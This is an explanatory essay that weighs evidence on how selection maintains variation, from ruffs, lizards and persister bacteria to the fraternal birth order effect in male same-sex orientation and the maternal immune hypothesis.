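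None of this means that selection favors sickle-cell disease. It favors people with one copy, and the disease is a by-product of their advantage. Showing that selection maintains a gene variant is therefore easier than showing that it favors a trait the variant causes. Four tests cover both claims:

1. Researchers know what produces the different types, such as a particular gene or a switch in development.
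2. They have measured how well each type, or the carriers of each variant, survives and reproduces.
3. That success changes with the environment, or with how common each type is, in the way the explanation predicts.
4. The type has features that suit it to a role and are hard to explain as damage or side effects.

Sickle-cell disease passes the tests of mechanism, fitness and dependence on the environment but shows no sign of design, a pattern expected of a by-product.

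### Three kinds of male ruff

The ruff is a shorebird whose males gather at display grounds called leks to court females. Most males are "independents", which grow dark ornamental feathers and fight for small territories. "Satellites", roughly 10 to 20% of males, have pale ornamental feathers and display alongside an independent without challenging him. "Faeders", about 1%, look like females and sneak matings.

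*A dominant allele controls development into female mimic male and diminutive female ruffs* (Lank, Farrell and colleagues, 2013) describes a breeding experiment with faeders, male ruffs that mimic females. The researchers bred two wild faeders and their faeder sons with females from a captive flock that had never produced faeders. Of the faeders' 42 sons, 55% were faeders, compared with none of the 171 sons of other males. Nearly half of the faeders' daughters were unusually small. These are the proportions expected if a single dominant variant produces both faeders and small females.

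The variant is an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has flipped end to end. A flipped stretch rarely exchanges DNA with an unflipped one, so its hundred or so genes pass to offspring as a block. Embryos with two copies of the inversion die. The inversion arose about 3.8 million years ago, and satellites carry a later version of it.

Loveland, Zemella and colleagues (2025), in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs*, found evidence that selection favored the low blood testosterone of satellites and faeders, rather than it resulting from the harmful mutations that tend to build up in an inversion. One gene in the inversion makes an enzyme that converts testosterone into a weaker hormone. The faeder version of the enzyme works more than three times as efficiently as the original, and its sequence shows signs of positive selection. The gene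 is also highly active in the blood of satellites and faeders but almost inactive in that of independents. In their testes, however, satellites and faeders have seven to eight times as much testosterone as independents, so they can presumably make plenty of sperm without becoming aggressive. Faeders also have disproportionately large testes, which is useful because their matings are few and hurried.

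Satellites and faeders do not appear to be independents that cannot win a territory. Spezie, Dinya and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct space-use patterns are associated with alternative reproductive tactics in lekking ruffs*, housed groups of five satellites or five faeders with females and no independents. Neither type began to keep to small, separate areas as independents do. The experiment used only ten males of each type, all captive, but its result agrees with the genetic evidence that the types are fixed.

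The evidence on fitness is less complete. *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* (Giraldo-Deck, Loveland and colleagues, 2022) followed 186 captive females for three years. In the time an independent female would take to lay 100 eggs, she would raise about 25 fledglings, a satellite female about 16 and a faeder female only 3. Few faeder females bred, however, and their figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 16. For the faeder variant to stay at a steady frequency, each faeder male would have to fertilize about three times as many eggs as an independent male. If longer life alone made up the difference, faeder females would have to live about eight times as long as independent females.

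Nobody has measured that threefold advantage in wild males. Giraldo-Deck and colleagues inferred it from the variant's persistence. People often reason the same way about same-sex orientation, arguing that because the trait persists, some benefit must offset its reproductive disadvantage. The inference is much safer for the ruff. If faeder males did no better than independents, then given the figures for females, the inversion would lose over 40% of its copies each generation. Mutation could not replace them, because it would have to recreate the same inversion along with millions of years of accumulated changes, but it can keep replenishing the small-effect variants described earlier.

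How selection keeps faeders at about 1% is also uncertain. Giraldo-Deck and colleagues suggest that sneaking works best when few males do it, which is plausible but untested.

### Lizards that beat each other in a circle

The evidence that success depends on frequency is much better for side-blotched lizards in California. Males with orange throats take large territories from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males hold no territory and sneak matings with the orange males' females, because orange males have too much ground to watch. Blue males guard fewer females closely and keep yellow males out. Each type beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, and in the wild their numbers rise and fall in cycles of four to five years.

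Weather or chance could produce such cycles, so in 1999 field researchers stocked three rock outcrops with lizards from laboratory crosses, making a different color most common on each. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, analyzed 14 years of counts from these outcrops and 25 years from an undisturbed population. Each color did best when the color it beats was common and worst when it was common itself. Climate also synchronized the four populations within a decade, although the three stocked ones had started with very different color frequencies.

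Like most earlier modelers of these lizards, Friedman and colleagues assumed that three variants of one gene produced the three colors. Other researchers had argued that males developed different colors in response to their surroundings. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) showed that there are only two variants. They compared the DNA of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found one region that differed, next to a gene involved in making both pigments and brain chemicals. All the orange males had two copies of the "orange" version, and 42 of the blue males had at least one "blue" copy. Yellow males had no version of their own, and most were genetically like blue ones.

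Corl and colleagues think that a male with a blue copy turns yellow if he fails to get a territory. Some yellow males turn blue late in the season when a territory opens up, which supports this idea. Fourteen years of surveys also fit it better than the old account, because yellow and blue males became common in the same years, whereas three competing variants should have made each other rarer. No one has yet directly tested what triggers the color, which is difficult because males do not develop their colors in captivity, as The New York Times (2026) reports.

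The DNA also provides evidence of selection, independent of field counts. If selection has kept two versions of a region for a very long time, they should have accumulated many differences. Genetic diversity in this region is about ten times the genome's average and the highest anywhere in it. In simulated populations of 100 lizards, the old three-variant system lost a variant in 91% of runs, while a two-variant system in which 40% of blue-carriers turn yellow lost one in only 3%.

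If this account is right, yellow males show that a type can be adaptive even when it has fewer offspring than the others. A male without a territory who sneaks may have fewer offspring than a male who holds one, but more than he would have if he didn't sneak. A fair test therefore compares how many offspring an individual has with how many it could have had by behaving differently in the same circumstances. For a gay man, that could be very different from comparing him with the average heterosexual man.

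Other cases that look similar have weaker support. European wall lizards also have three throat colors, and biologists looked for three matching strategies. *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use*, a field study, reported no evidence of them. Yet the colors had coexisted for millions of years until a new, aggressive form began to spread from around Rome. Yellow and orange disappear in the populations it reaches, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Hulk’ wall lizards cause millions of years of color diversity to disappear* (2026). Something probably maintained the colors, but nobody has shown what function they served.

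An advantage for rare types is easy to propose, but Iserbyt, Bots and colleagues (2013), in *Negative frequency-dependent selection or alternative reproductive tactics*, noted that remarkably few field studies had related the frequency of types to their fitness. The advantage can also reverse. According to *Frequency-dependent selection by wild birds promotes polymorphism in model salamanders*, birds in some earlier experiments took the common form of artificial prey more often, but switched to the rare form when prey were very dense.

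### Seeds and bacteria that hedge

In deserts, some seeds stay dormant through a year in which they could have germinated. This could be bet-hedging, or the seeds could be slow or damaged. Only bet-hedging predicts more dormancy in species that face greater risk. Lawrence Venable tested this in *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals* (2007), using 22 years of records on ten plant species in the Sonoran Desert. The more a species' reproductive success varied from year to year, the smaller the share of its seeds that germinated.

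In *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants* (2014), Jennifer Gremer and Venable calculated the best germination rate for each of 12 species from its survival and seed production. The calculated rates matched the observed ones well, but only when the calculation included competition among seedlings. The seeds therefore germinate much as a specific model predicts, for a benefit the researchers measured, whereas no comparable calculation exists for same-sex orientation.

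Bacteria also appear to hedge. An antibiotic that kills nearly all of a colony often leaves a few "persister" cells. These cells have no resistance mutation, and their descendants are as vulnerable as the original colony. In *Bacterial Persistence as a Phenotypic Switch*, Balaban, Merrin and colleagues (2004) filmed individual *E. coli* cells in narrow channels before, during and after treatment. In a strain with unusually many persisters, the survivors had been growing slowly or not at all before the drug arrived. Slow growth means they leave fewer offspring in good conditions, but it lets them survive bad conditions such as antibiotic treatment.

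It is less clear whether selection produced persistence. Paul Johnson and Bruce Levin (2013) argued that persisters may be accidents, because some cellular errors stop growth and antibiotics happen to spare cells that are not growing. They called this "persistence as stuff happens". *Frequency of antibiotic application drives rapid evolutionary adaptation of Escherichia coli persistence* (Van den Bergh, Michiels and colleagues, 2016) showed that selection can at least change how often persisters form. Bacteria exposed to antibiotics at different intervals evolved different levels of persistence, roughly as bet-hedging theory predicts. Persistence may therefore have begun as a malfunction, with selection later adjusting its frequency.

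### Workers without offspring

Sterile ant workers are the clearest case of a role that excludes reproduction. In most species, a female larva can become a queen or a worker, usually depending on food and hormones. In *Pheidole* ants, the workers have no ovaries, and some become soldiers with huge heads and powerful jaws. Damage would explain the missing ovaries but not the soldiers' heads and jaws.

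*Increased soldier production in ant colonies exposed to intraspecific competition* (Passera, Roncin et al., 1996) found that *Pheidole* colonies raised a larger share of soldiers when they could detect a rival colony. The workers' genes reach the next generation through the queen's offspring, who are the workers' brothers and sisters.

If selection had shaped gay people as helpers in much the way it shaped worker ants, they should have traits that direct effort toward relatives, and their help should raise the relatives' number of surviving children. But worker castes have had more than 100 million years to evolve, and a younger or weaker adaptation might be far less specialized. A lack of specialized traits would therefore be stronger evidence against an elaborate helping role than against a slight tendency to help.

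### Sexual antagonism in the laboratory

In the ruff, a variant harms females and probably benefits males, but it affects a hundred genes. Kaufmann, Howie and Immonen (2023), in *Sexually antagonistic selection maintains genetic variance when sexual dimorphism evolves*, tested whether this kind of conflict between the sexes also preserves variation in body size, an ordinary trait that many genes influence. They bred seed beetles for ten generations, selecting for smaller males and larger females in some lines, selecting only for smaller males in others, and choosing parents at random in a third set. They used family records for about 22,000 beetles to estimate how much of the variation in size was genetic.

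Genes for size have largely the same effect in male and female beetles, so selecting small males also made females smaller and reduced genetic variation in both sexes. Selecting the sexes in opposite directions preserved significantly more variation. But those lines still ended with less than the original population, and they lost as much variation on the sex chromosomes as the lines in which only males were selected. The experiment therefore shows that sexual antagonism slows the loss of variation over ten generations, which is consistent with the model by Flintham and colleagues, in which most such variation eventually disappears.

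Sexually antagonistic variants are hard to identify, even in fruit flies, which geneticists have studied for a century. McAllester and Pool (2025), in *The potential of inversions to accumulate balanced sexual antagonism*, looked for the same conflict in four natural fruit fly inversions. One helped males reproduce but lowered survival, more so in females, and another improved survival, especially in females. The other two showed no significant trade-off. The journal's assessment rated the evidence "incomplete". The evidence for an advantage of being rare, which would keep both versions in the population, came from simulations.

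### Noise, accidents and mutational load

Much variation needs no adaptive explanation. The left and right sides of a fruit fly differ slightly, and Jerry Coyne tried to breed flies in which the difference always favored the same side. He reported in *Lack of response to selection for directional asymmetry in Drosophila melanogaster* (1987) that he failed, because the differences were not heritable.

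A heritable and costly trait can also become common by accident. On the Pacific atoll of Pingelap, between 4 and 10% of people see no color and find daylight painful. A typhoon around 1775 left only about 20 survivors, one of whom evidently carried the recessive variant that causes the condition. Its prevalence alone could not show whether selection maintains it, but the island's history and the condition's rarity elsewhere indicate that selection does not. Same-sex orientation occurs at similar rates in many countries, so a local accident of this kind cannot explain it.

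Achondroplasia, a common cause of short stature, is an example of mutational load in a single gene. It affects about 1 birth in 25,000. Around 80% of affected children have parents of average height and carry a new mutation, and the risk rises with the father's age.

Harmful mutations and adaptation can also occur together. White-throated sparrows come in white-striped and tan-striped types, and most birds mate with the opposite type. This keeps both types in the population, even though the chromosome behind the white stripe carries many harmful mutations, according to *Genetic and Molecular Basis of Feather Diversity in Birds*. Finding harmful mutations in a variant therefore does not prove that selection has no effect on it.

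### Is human psychological variation adaptive?

Psychologists have had a version of this argument about personality. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that most heritable psychological differences are minor variation, by-products or noise, not adaptations. A complex mental mechanism, like an eye, needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction shuffles those genes every generation, so if parents had genes for two different designs, their children would get an unworkable mixture of parts. Complex mechanisms must therefore be nearly universal. Some heritable differences may be a defense against parasites. Parasites adapt to the most common body chemistry, which gives people with rare proteins an advantage.

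Their argument allows for different types if a single switch selects between designs that every individual's genes can build, as with the sexes. The animal cases fit this well. The switch is an inversion whose genes are inherited together in the ruff, one small region of DNA in the lizards, and a larva's food and hormones in ants.

This counts against the idea that many scattered genes build a special psychology in gay people. It counts less against the idea that only the target of attraction changes. Men and women carry nearly all the same genes, so a man already has most of the genes that lead women to be attracted to men, and a few influences on development might be enough to produce that attraction.

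In *The Evolution of Personality Variation in Humans and Other Animals* (2006), Daniel Nettle argued that every major dimension of personality has costs as well as benefits, so no single level is best everywhere. Extraverts, for example, have more sexual partners but are hospitalized more often. Among great tits, a small European bird, bold individuals survive better in some years and cautious ones in others, depending on the food supply. Selection that keeps changing direction could preserve the whole range of personalities.

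The two positions overlap, because Nettle's trade-offs concern how strongly a shared mechanism is set, and Tooby and Cosmides accept that such settings vary. They disagree about whether selection maintains the variation, and Nettle's case that it does is weaker for people than for birds. Almost any trait has some cost and some benefit, but the models showed that most trade-offs eventually remove variation.

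*Maintenance of Genetic Variation in Human Personality* (Verweij, Yang and colleagues, 2012) examined this question using genetic data from more than 8,000 people. Common variants with additive effects accounted for only about 7% of the variation in personality on average, and people with more closely related parents tended to have less socially desirable traits. Both findings fit a balance between mutation and selection better than Nettle's account. The evidence is indirect and would not reveal a trade-off that maintained a small part of the variation. But nobody has yet shown, to the standard of the lizard studies, that selection maintains human personality differences.

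## Counts of older brothers in surveys and population registers

No known gene or developmental switch produces same-sex orientation the way an inversion produces faeder ruffs. In many samples, however, gay men have more older brothers on average than heterosexual men. Researchers call this the fraternal birth order effect, and most of them suspect that it results from the mother's immune reaction to earlier male fetuses. If they are right, some men are gay partly because of their mothers' earlier pregnancies and not only because of their own genes. How much this explains depends on how large the effect is, whether it also occurs in women, and whether older brothers contribute to same-sex orientation or gay men tend to come from larger families.

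### Older brothers and odds ratios

Around 1940, Lang reported that gay men had more brothers than sisters, and in 1962 Slater reported that they tended to come late in the birth order. An excess of older brothers would produce both patterns, and in 1996 the psychologists Ray Blanchard and Anthony Bogaert reported one. They compared 302 gay men with 302 heterosexual men, using logistic regression to estimate how the odds of being gay changed with the number of older brothers, older sisters, younger brothers or younger sisters while the other three numbers stayed fixed. Only older brothers made a clear difference, and each one raised the odds by about a third.

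The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If 2% of men without older brothers are gay, their odds of being gay are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. At an odds ratio of 1.33 per older brother, three older brothers multiply those odds by 1.33³, or 2.35, which gives odds of 0.048 and a probability of about 4.6%. At an odds ratio of 1.08, a figure from Dutch population registers, three older brothers raise the probability only to about 2.5%.

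In the 1996 study, gay and heterosexual men had almost the same raw average number of older brothers, 0.71 and 0.69 respectively, according to *The fraternal birth-order effect as a statistical artefact* (Vilsmeier and colleagues, 2023). Gay men had fewer older sisters, 0.60 against 0.68, so the effect emerged only when the regression compared men with the same numbers of other siblings. In a second 1996 paper, Blanchard and Bogaert used interviews collected by the sex researcher Alfred Kinsey and found a wider raw gap, 0.70 older brothers for gay men against 0.58 for heterosexual men. The later dispute is largely about which comparison is right.

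### Brothers reared apart and stepbrothers

Older brothers might affect orientation socially, either through sexual contact between brothers or because parents become less strict with younger sons, who then find it easier to say that they are gay. If either explanation is right, stepbrothers and adoptive brothers should matter as much as biological ones, and a brother who grew up elsewhere should not matter.

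Bogaert tested this in 2006 and found the opposite. *Fecundity of Paternal and Maternal Non-Parental Female Relatives* reports that biological older brothers raised the odds of same-sex orientation even when they had grown up in a different household, while stepbrothers and adoptive brothers had no effect. *Increased birth rank of homosexual males* (Raymond, Turek and colleagues, 2023) notes that how much time a man had spent with his older brothers made no difference either.

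*Examining the Fraternal Birth Order Effect and Sexual Orientation* (Fořt, Kunc and colleagues, 2024), a later survey of 698 gay and 843 heterosexual men in Czechia and Slovakia, found a similar pattern. Each older brother with the same mother multiplied the odds of being gay by 1.35. For stepbrothers and half-brothers through the father, the figure was 1.07, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. One result being significant and the other not does not by itself show that the two effects differ, especially as few men have many older stepbrothers. Still, the two studies together make a purely social explanation unlikely, at least one that depends on living with an older brother.

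### Late birth and large families

Birth order and family size are hard to separate because people with many older siblings come from large families. A child picked at random from a two-child family has 0.5 older siblings on average, and one from a four-child family has 1.5. If all gay men came from four-child families and all heterosexual men from two-child families, gay men would average one more older sibling, and about 0.5 more older brothers, even if birth order had no effect on sexual orientation.

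An older-brother effect can also look like a maternal fertility effect. If each older brother raises the odds of being gay, any sample of gay men will include more men from large families, and their mothers will seem unusually fertile. Raymond, Turek and colleagues point out that either effect alone can therefore produce both the extra older brothers and the apparently higher fertility.

Sexual antagonism predicts that gay men's mothers will be unusually fertile, because the same gene variants would raise women's fertility and make their sons more likely to be gay. An effect of older brothers requires no such variants. A man's odds of being gay would depend on how many older brothers he has, so brothers with identical genes could have different odds.

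The mathematician Tanya Khovanova proposed separating the effect of older brothers from that of fertile mothers by looking only at families with one or two sons. If older brothers matter, second sons should be gay more often than first sons in two-son families. First sons in two-son families should be gay more often than only sons if the mother's fertility matters. Blanchard, Krupp and colleagues (2020), in *A method yielding comparable estimates of the fraternal birth order*, applied this method to archived data and found no sign that gay men's mothers were more fertile. Where families are large, the method can discard more than 60% of the men in a sample. It also ignores daughters, so it cannot show whether second sons differ because they have an older brother or because they have more older siblings of either sex.

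### Is the effect a statistical artifact?

In 2018 Blanchard combined 30 samples, with 7,140 homosexual and 12,837 heterosexual men, in a meta-analysis. He used the older brothers odds ratio, which counts siblings rather than the men who reported them. It is the number of older brothers divided by the number of all other siblings for gay men, divided by the same figure for heterosexual men. The average was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.33 to 1.62. In the 18 samples that Blanchard classed as "non-feminine/cisgender", it was 1.27.

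The geneticist Brendan Zietsch objected that the inclusion criteria had left out every study that selected people without regard to their orientation. In response, Blanchard analyzed six such samples separately and got a figure of 1.21.

Vilsmeier and colleagues argue that none of these figures shows an effect specific to older brothers. The odds ratio compares older brothers with all other siblings, so it rises above 1 whenever gay men have more older siblings of both sexes. In a typical sample from these meta-analyses, 58% of gay men's siblings were older, compared with 48% of heterosexual men's. Even if 51.5% of older siblings are male in both groups, as at birth, older brothers make up 29.9% of gay men's siblings and 24.7% of heterosexual men's, which gives an odds ratio of 1.30.

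They recommend comparing older brothers with older sisters only. Their counts for Blanchard's samples show how much this matters:

| Siblings reported | By homosexual men | By heterosexual men |
|---|---|---|
| Older brothers | 5,447 | 7,245 |
| Older sisters | 4,523 | 6,885 |
| All siblings except older brothers | 11,926 | 21,662 |

Blanchard's measure gives (5,447/11,926) ÷ (7,245/21,662), or 1.37. With only older sisters in the denominators, the ratio is 1.14. (These are simple totals. Averaging the studies, as a meta-analysis does, gives slightly higher figures.)

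Vilsmeier and colleagues simulated samples of 700 gay and 700 heterosexual men to see how often the usual methods mislead. Each older brother raised the odds of being gay by a third in some simulations, lowered them by a third in others, and had no effect in the rest. The researchers also varied how many of gay men's siblings were older. When gay men had more older siblings of both sexes, the usual measures often indicated an effect of older brothers where there was none. In some conditions they did so even when older brothers lowered the odds. Methods that adjusted for the number of older siblings gave false positives less than 5% of the time. Analyses that simply entered the numbers of older brothers and older sisters often missed a real effect when gay men came from smaller families.

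The same paper then pooled 64 samples of men and 17 of women, about 1.13 million people in all. Across all 64 samples of men, the odds of an older sibling being a brother were 1.13 times as high for gay men as for heterosexual men. The results varied so much between samples that a new study could plausibly find a ratio anywhere from 0.88 to 1.46. The paper also used a "multiverse" approach, repeating the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. For men, this produced 1,628 meta-analyses. Of their average ratios, 96% were above 1, but the middle half were only between 1.05 and 1.15.

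For women the average was 1.07, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.30. This estimate is too imprecise to show either an effect in women or a difference between women and men. Earlier researchers had taken the lack of a significant effect in women as evidence that the effect was specific to men.

Two patterns suggest that the published studies exaggerate the effect. Small studies found larger effects than big ones, which often happens when journals or researchers favor positive results. Samples included in earlier meta-analyses averaged 1.16, compared with 1.00 for the other samples. Part of the difference between samples came from studies of people diagnosed with gender dysphoria, which averaged 1.36, compared with 1.09 for the rest. Some of those studies did not measure orientation and used the diagnosis as a substitute.

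Blanchard and his colleague Malvina Skorska published a reply in 2022, while the critique was still a preprint. They read the critique as denying any evidence for the effect in men or women. Vilsmeier and colleagues say they never claimed this, and despite their title, they accept the Dutch register data as strong evidence of an effect in both sexes. Blanchard and Skorska also concluded that the effect occurs in women as well as men.

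They also proposed checking the heterosexual comparison groups. About 106 boys are born for every 100 girls, so heterosexual people should have older brothers and older sisters in roughly that ratio. In the samples from Blanchard's 2018 meta-analysis, the ratio was 105 to 100 for heterosexual people and 120 to 100 for gay men. In the multiverse analysis, however, the largest group of heterosexual men, 429,181 Danes, averaged 0.34 older brothers and 0.27 older sisters, or roughly 125 to 100. Such a high ratio in the comparison group could hide an excess of older brothers among gay men, so some of the weaker results in the critique may be underestimates.

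Raymond, Turek and colleagues distrust all such ratios, including the corrected one, because gay and heterosexual samples may differ in age and social background, which affect family size. That objection seems weaker for comparisons of older brothers with older sisters, because an older sibling is about as likely to be a boy in a large family as in a small one.

The corrected ratio is also a good test of the original claim. If each older brother raised the odds by a third and older sisters had no effect, the ratio should be near 1.33 whatever the mix of family sizes. The pooled estimate is well below that, at 1.13, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.20. But the ratio measures only the effect of older brothers relative to that of older sisters. If both raise the odds, their shared effect cancels out, and each older brother multiplies the odds by more than 1.13.

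### Models of birth order and family size together

*A Current Approach to Logistic Regression Analysis of Birth Order* (Blanchard, Kabátek and Zdaniuk, 2025) describes a newer method that estimates these effects together. The main variables in its regression are a person's total number of siblings, number of older brothers and number of older sisters. With the total and the number of older sisters fixed, one more older brother means one fewer younger sibling, so the model compares people from families of the same size who have different birth positions. The model measures the effect of family size as the effect of adding a younger sibling. Because that sibling is born after the person, any such effect must come from later childhood or from differences between families.

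In a reanalysis of data from 1998 on 385 gay and 225 heterosexual men, replacing a younger sibling with an older brother multiplied the odds of being gay by 1.33. Replacing a younger sibling with an older sister had no significant effect, and neither did family size.

The largest application of this approach uses Dutch population registers covering 9,073,496 people, of whom 26,542 men and 33,534 women had entered a same-sex marriage or registered partnership. The registers identify siblings through their mothers, so the data do not depend on memory or on who volunteers for a survey. The researchers compared people born in the same years, because same-sex unions became more common while families were shrinking.

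Each additional older brother multiplied the odds of a same-sex union by 1.08 in men and 1.06 in women. These figures are low partly because an additional brother also makes the family larger, and in the Dutch data people from larger families were less likely to enter same-sex unions. In families of equal size, a man with an older brother had about 1.22 times the odds of a man with a younger brother. In *Study of nine million people* (Perales, Ablaza and Kabatek, 2022), men with one older brother were 12% more likely to enter a same-sex union than men with one older sister. This is very close to the 1.13 from the multiverse analysis, which used different data and methods. For men, older brothers therefore do seem to matter more than older sisters, but by much less than a third.

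Older sisters also raised the odds in the Dutch data. Raymond, Turek and colleagues had shown that older sisters can appear to have an effect simply because men with more older brothers tend to have more older sisters too. That cannot explain the Dutch result, since the model controlled for the number of older brothers.

Marriage is an imperfect measure of orientation because many gay people never marry, and some families make marrying easier than others do. Older sisters might be more supportive of a brother's marriage to a man. Kabátek and Blanchard (2024), in *Birth Order and Family Size of UK Biobank Subjects*, could check this with sexual histories from the UK Biobank, a large British health study of volunteers aged 40 to 69. They classed people as homosexual if at least 80% of their sexual partners had been of their own sex. This gave 1,369 homosexual men and 416 homosexual women, whom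 they compared with 75,944 heterosexual men and 89,770 heterosexual women.

Older brothers raised the odds of homosexuality in both sexes. Gay men had 0.39 older brothers on average, compared with 0.30 for heterosexual men, and lesbians had 0.43, compared with 0.32 for heterosexual women. Older sisters also raised the odds in men, but not detectably in women. The effect of older sisters in men makes it less likely that the Dutch result merely reflected attitudes to marriage. The study could not establish whether older brothers had a larger effect than older sisters.

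The Biobank's sibling data are poor, as Kabátek and Blanchard acknowledge. The questionnaire told people to leave out half-siblings, although about one adult in six has them. It also didn't ask about older brothers and older sisters separately, so the researchers had to work out the numbers from other answers. This was impossible for middle children with both brothers and sisters, who had to be excluded. Heterosexual women reported 113 older brothers for every 100 older sisters, which suggests that the women sampled were not fully representative. The study is also not wholly independent of earlier work, since Kabátek worked on the Dutch registers and Blanchard helped discover the effect. But Blanchard had long held that the effect was confined to men, so this result went against his earlier position.

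In Samoa, researchers compared androphilic males with other men and found an odds ratio for androphilia of 1.19 per older brother. Older sisters had about the same effect. In the Czech and Slovak survey, older brothers also raised women's odds of same-sex orientation, although some other recent studies have found no effect in lesbians.

Once birth order is taken into account, none of these joint models supports the idea that gay men come from larger families. The Biobank study found no relation between family size and homosexuality in either sex, and the Samoan study found no significant difference in mothers' fertility. In the Dutch registers, people from larger families were less likely to enter same-sex unions. Raymond, Turek and colleagues used a different method and data from France, Indonesia and Greece, and they too found no extra fertility among mothers or maternal aunts, although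 they found support for an effect of older brothers in two sets of family records.

This is evidence against sexual antagonism, though not all of it is strong. In simulations, the joint model was the worst of several methods at detecting an effect of family size, so a null result from a small sample means little. The Dutch sample is large enough, but social differences could distort its result. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of traditional families, which may have more children and be less accepting of gay ones. If gay children from these families are less likely to enter a same-sex union, a small fertility advantage in gay men's mothers could go unnoticed. They also warn that these models show associations, not causes, and that omitting an influence on one estimate can distort the others too.

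### Bisexual and asexual people

Data on bisexual and asexual people could help show how having older brothers affects attraction. If having older brothers also made men more likely to be asexual, the underlying process might reduce attraction to women as well as increase attraction to men. In the UK Biobank, neither older brothers nor older sisters affected the odds of being bisexual or asexual. But the study counted people as asexual if they had never had a sexual partner, which can happen for many reasons besides asexuality.

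In *Fraternal Birth Order Effect and Other Sibship Effects*, Fořt (2026) studied a Czech and Slovak sample, classifying people as asexual if they described themselves that way and as bisexual based on their attractions, fantasies, identity and partners. Replacing a younger brother with an older one multiplied men's odds of being bisexual by 1.66. The estimates for asexual men (1.70), asexual women (1.62) and bisexual women (1.46) were broadly similar, but none of these three was statistically significant. The study included only 58 asexual men and 32 asexual women, so it could easily have missed a real effect or overestimated a small one.

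A 2024 study of asexuality by Bozena Zdaniuk and colleagues found that men with more siblings were more likely to be asexual or bisexual, as were women with fewer older sisters. Older brothers had no clear effect on asexuality in either sex. The finding about men's family size contradicts the Biobank study, in which asexual people came from smaller families. According to Fořt, results for bisexual men also vary across other studies, while no study so far has found a significant effect of older brothers in bisexual women. The results for bisexual men may vary because some samples include more men who are attracted only to other men.

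### How many gay men the effect could account for

We can estimate the share of gay men whose orientation depends on this effect from the odds ratio and the number of older brothers that men have. Suppose that 75% of men have no older brother, 20% have one and 5% have two, for an average of 0.30, the same as among heterosexual men in the Biobank. In a population that would contain 1,000 gay men if older brothers had no effect, 750 of them would have no older brother, 200 would have one and 50 would have two. At an odds ratio of 1.33 per older brother, the 200 become about 266 and the 50 become about 88, which brings the total to 1,104. The effect then accounts for 104 of these men, or about 9%.

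The same calculation gives lower shares for the Dutch figures:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Chance of being gay with three older brothers, if 2% with none | Share of gay men accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more older brother, early surveys | 1.33 | 4.6% | 9% |
| Older instead of younger brother, Dutch registers | 1.22 | 3.6% | 6% |
| Older brother instead of older sister, Dutch registers | 1.12 | 2.8% | 4% |
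| One more older brother, Dutch registers | 1.08 | 2.5% | 2% |

The 6% figure is probably the best of these for modern families, because it comes from the best data and is based on comparing men from families of the same size. It depends on the association being causal and on same-sex unions being a fair guide to orientation. Only about 4% would be due to older brothers having a stronger effect than older sisters.

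The share of gay men whose orientation can be attributed to older brothers also depends on family size. If men had 0.6 older brothers on average, about as many as in the 1996 samples, an odds ratio of 1.33 per older brother would account for roughly 18% of gay men. The review *Biological, genetic, neurological and environmental influences on homosexuality* cites an estimate of about one in seven, which fits a large effect in fairly large families but is too high for today's smaller families and the Dutch odds ratios.

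Most gay men have no older brother. In the Biobank they averaged 0.39 older brothers, so at least 61% had none. Some researchers therefore think there are several routes to male same-sex orientation, only one of which involves older brothers. Fořt and colleagues describe a survey that sorted gay men into groups by whether they had older brothers, had gay relatives or were not right-handed. These features tended to occur in different men, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the largest group had none of the three.

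The older-brother effect also cannot explain why identical twins often differ in orientation, because both twins have the same older brothers.

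## Tests of the maternal immune explanation, and whether the effect has a function

Having older brothers slightly raises a man's odds of being gay, apparently even if he grew up apart from them, so researchers have looked for a cause in the womb. Something in the mother would have to change with each son she carries and stay changed until the next. Her immune system is the obvious candidate because it can remember foreign proteins for years. In 1997 Blanchard and Klassen proposed the maternal immune hypothesis, which holds that mothers become immunized against proteins that only males have, and that this affects the brains of later sons.

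### How one son could affect the next

Blanchard and colleagues describe the steps in this explanation. Cells or cell fragments from a male fetus enter the mother's blood, during childbirth or earlier. Some carry proteins made from genes on the Y chromosome, and her immune system treats these as foreign and makes antibodies to them. When she is next pregnant with a boy, the antibodies cross the placenta, enter his brain and bind to the same proteins on his nerve cells. This alters how his brain develops, and he may later be attracted to men. The main candidates for these proteins are NLGN4Y and PCDH11Y, which are both found on the surface of brain cells.

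Good evidence shows that fetal cells reach the mother. Fořt notes that they remain detectable in her blood for decades, and one team found male cells 27 years after a birth.

Mothers also develop immune reactions to male proteins. *Biodevelopmental Correlates of Sexual Orientation in Men* cites a study that found immune cells primed against a Y-linked protein in about 37% of women who had carried one boy and 50% of those who had carried at least two. But these were killer cells, and the hypothesis depends on antibodies. Such a reaction also cannot by itself be enough to produce same-sex orientation, since far fewer than half of second sons are gay.

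Hemolytic disease of the newborn shows that a mother's antibodies can cross the placenta and affect a later child. A mother whose red blood cells lack a protein that her baby's cells have may form antibodies to it. These antibodies can destroy the red blood cells of a baby in a later pregnancy, though the first child is usually unaffected.

No one has shown that antibodies to male proteins change the brain in a way that affects attraction. The closest evidence is an analogy from mice. *In utero exposure to endogenous maternal polyclonal anti-Caspr2 antibody* describes mice that made antibodies to the brain protein Caspr2 throughout pregnancy. Their male offspring, but not their female offspring, had altered brains and behavior. A mother's antibodies can therefore affect brain development in only one sex, but the altered behavior resembled autism and did not involve choice of partner.

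Fořt also cites a 2024 experiment in which male rats that preferred male partners tended to have mothers who had given birth before. Rat litters contain both sexes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of earlier brothers from that of earlier sisters.

### Antibodies in the mothers of gay men

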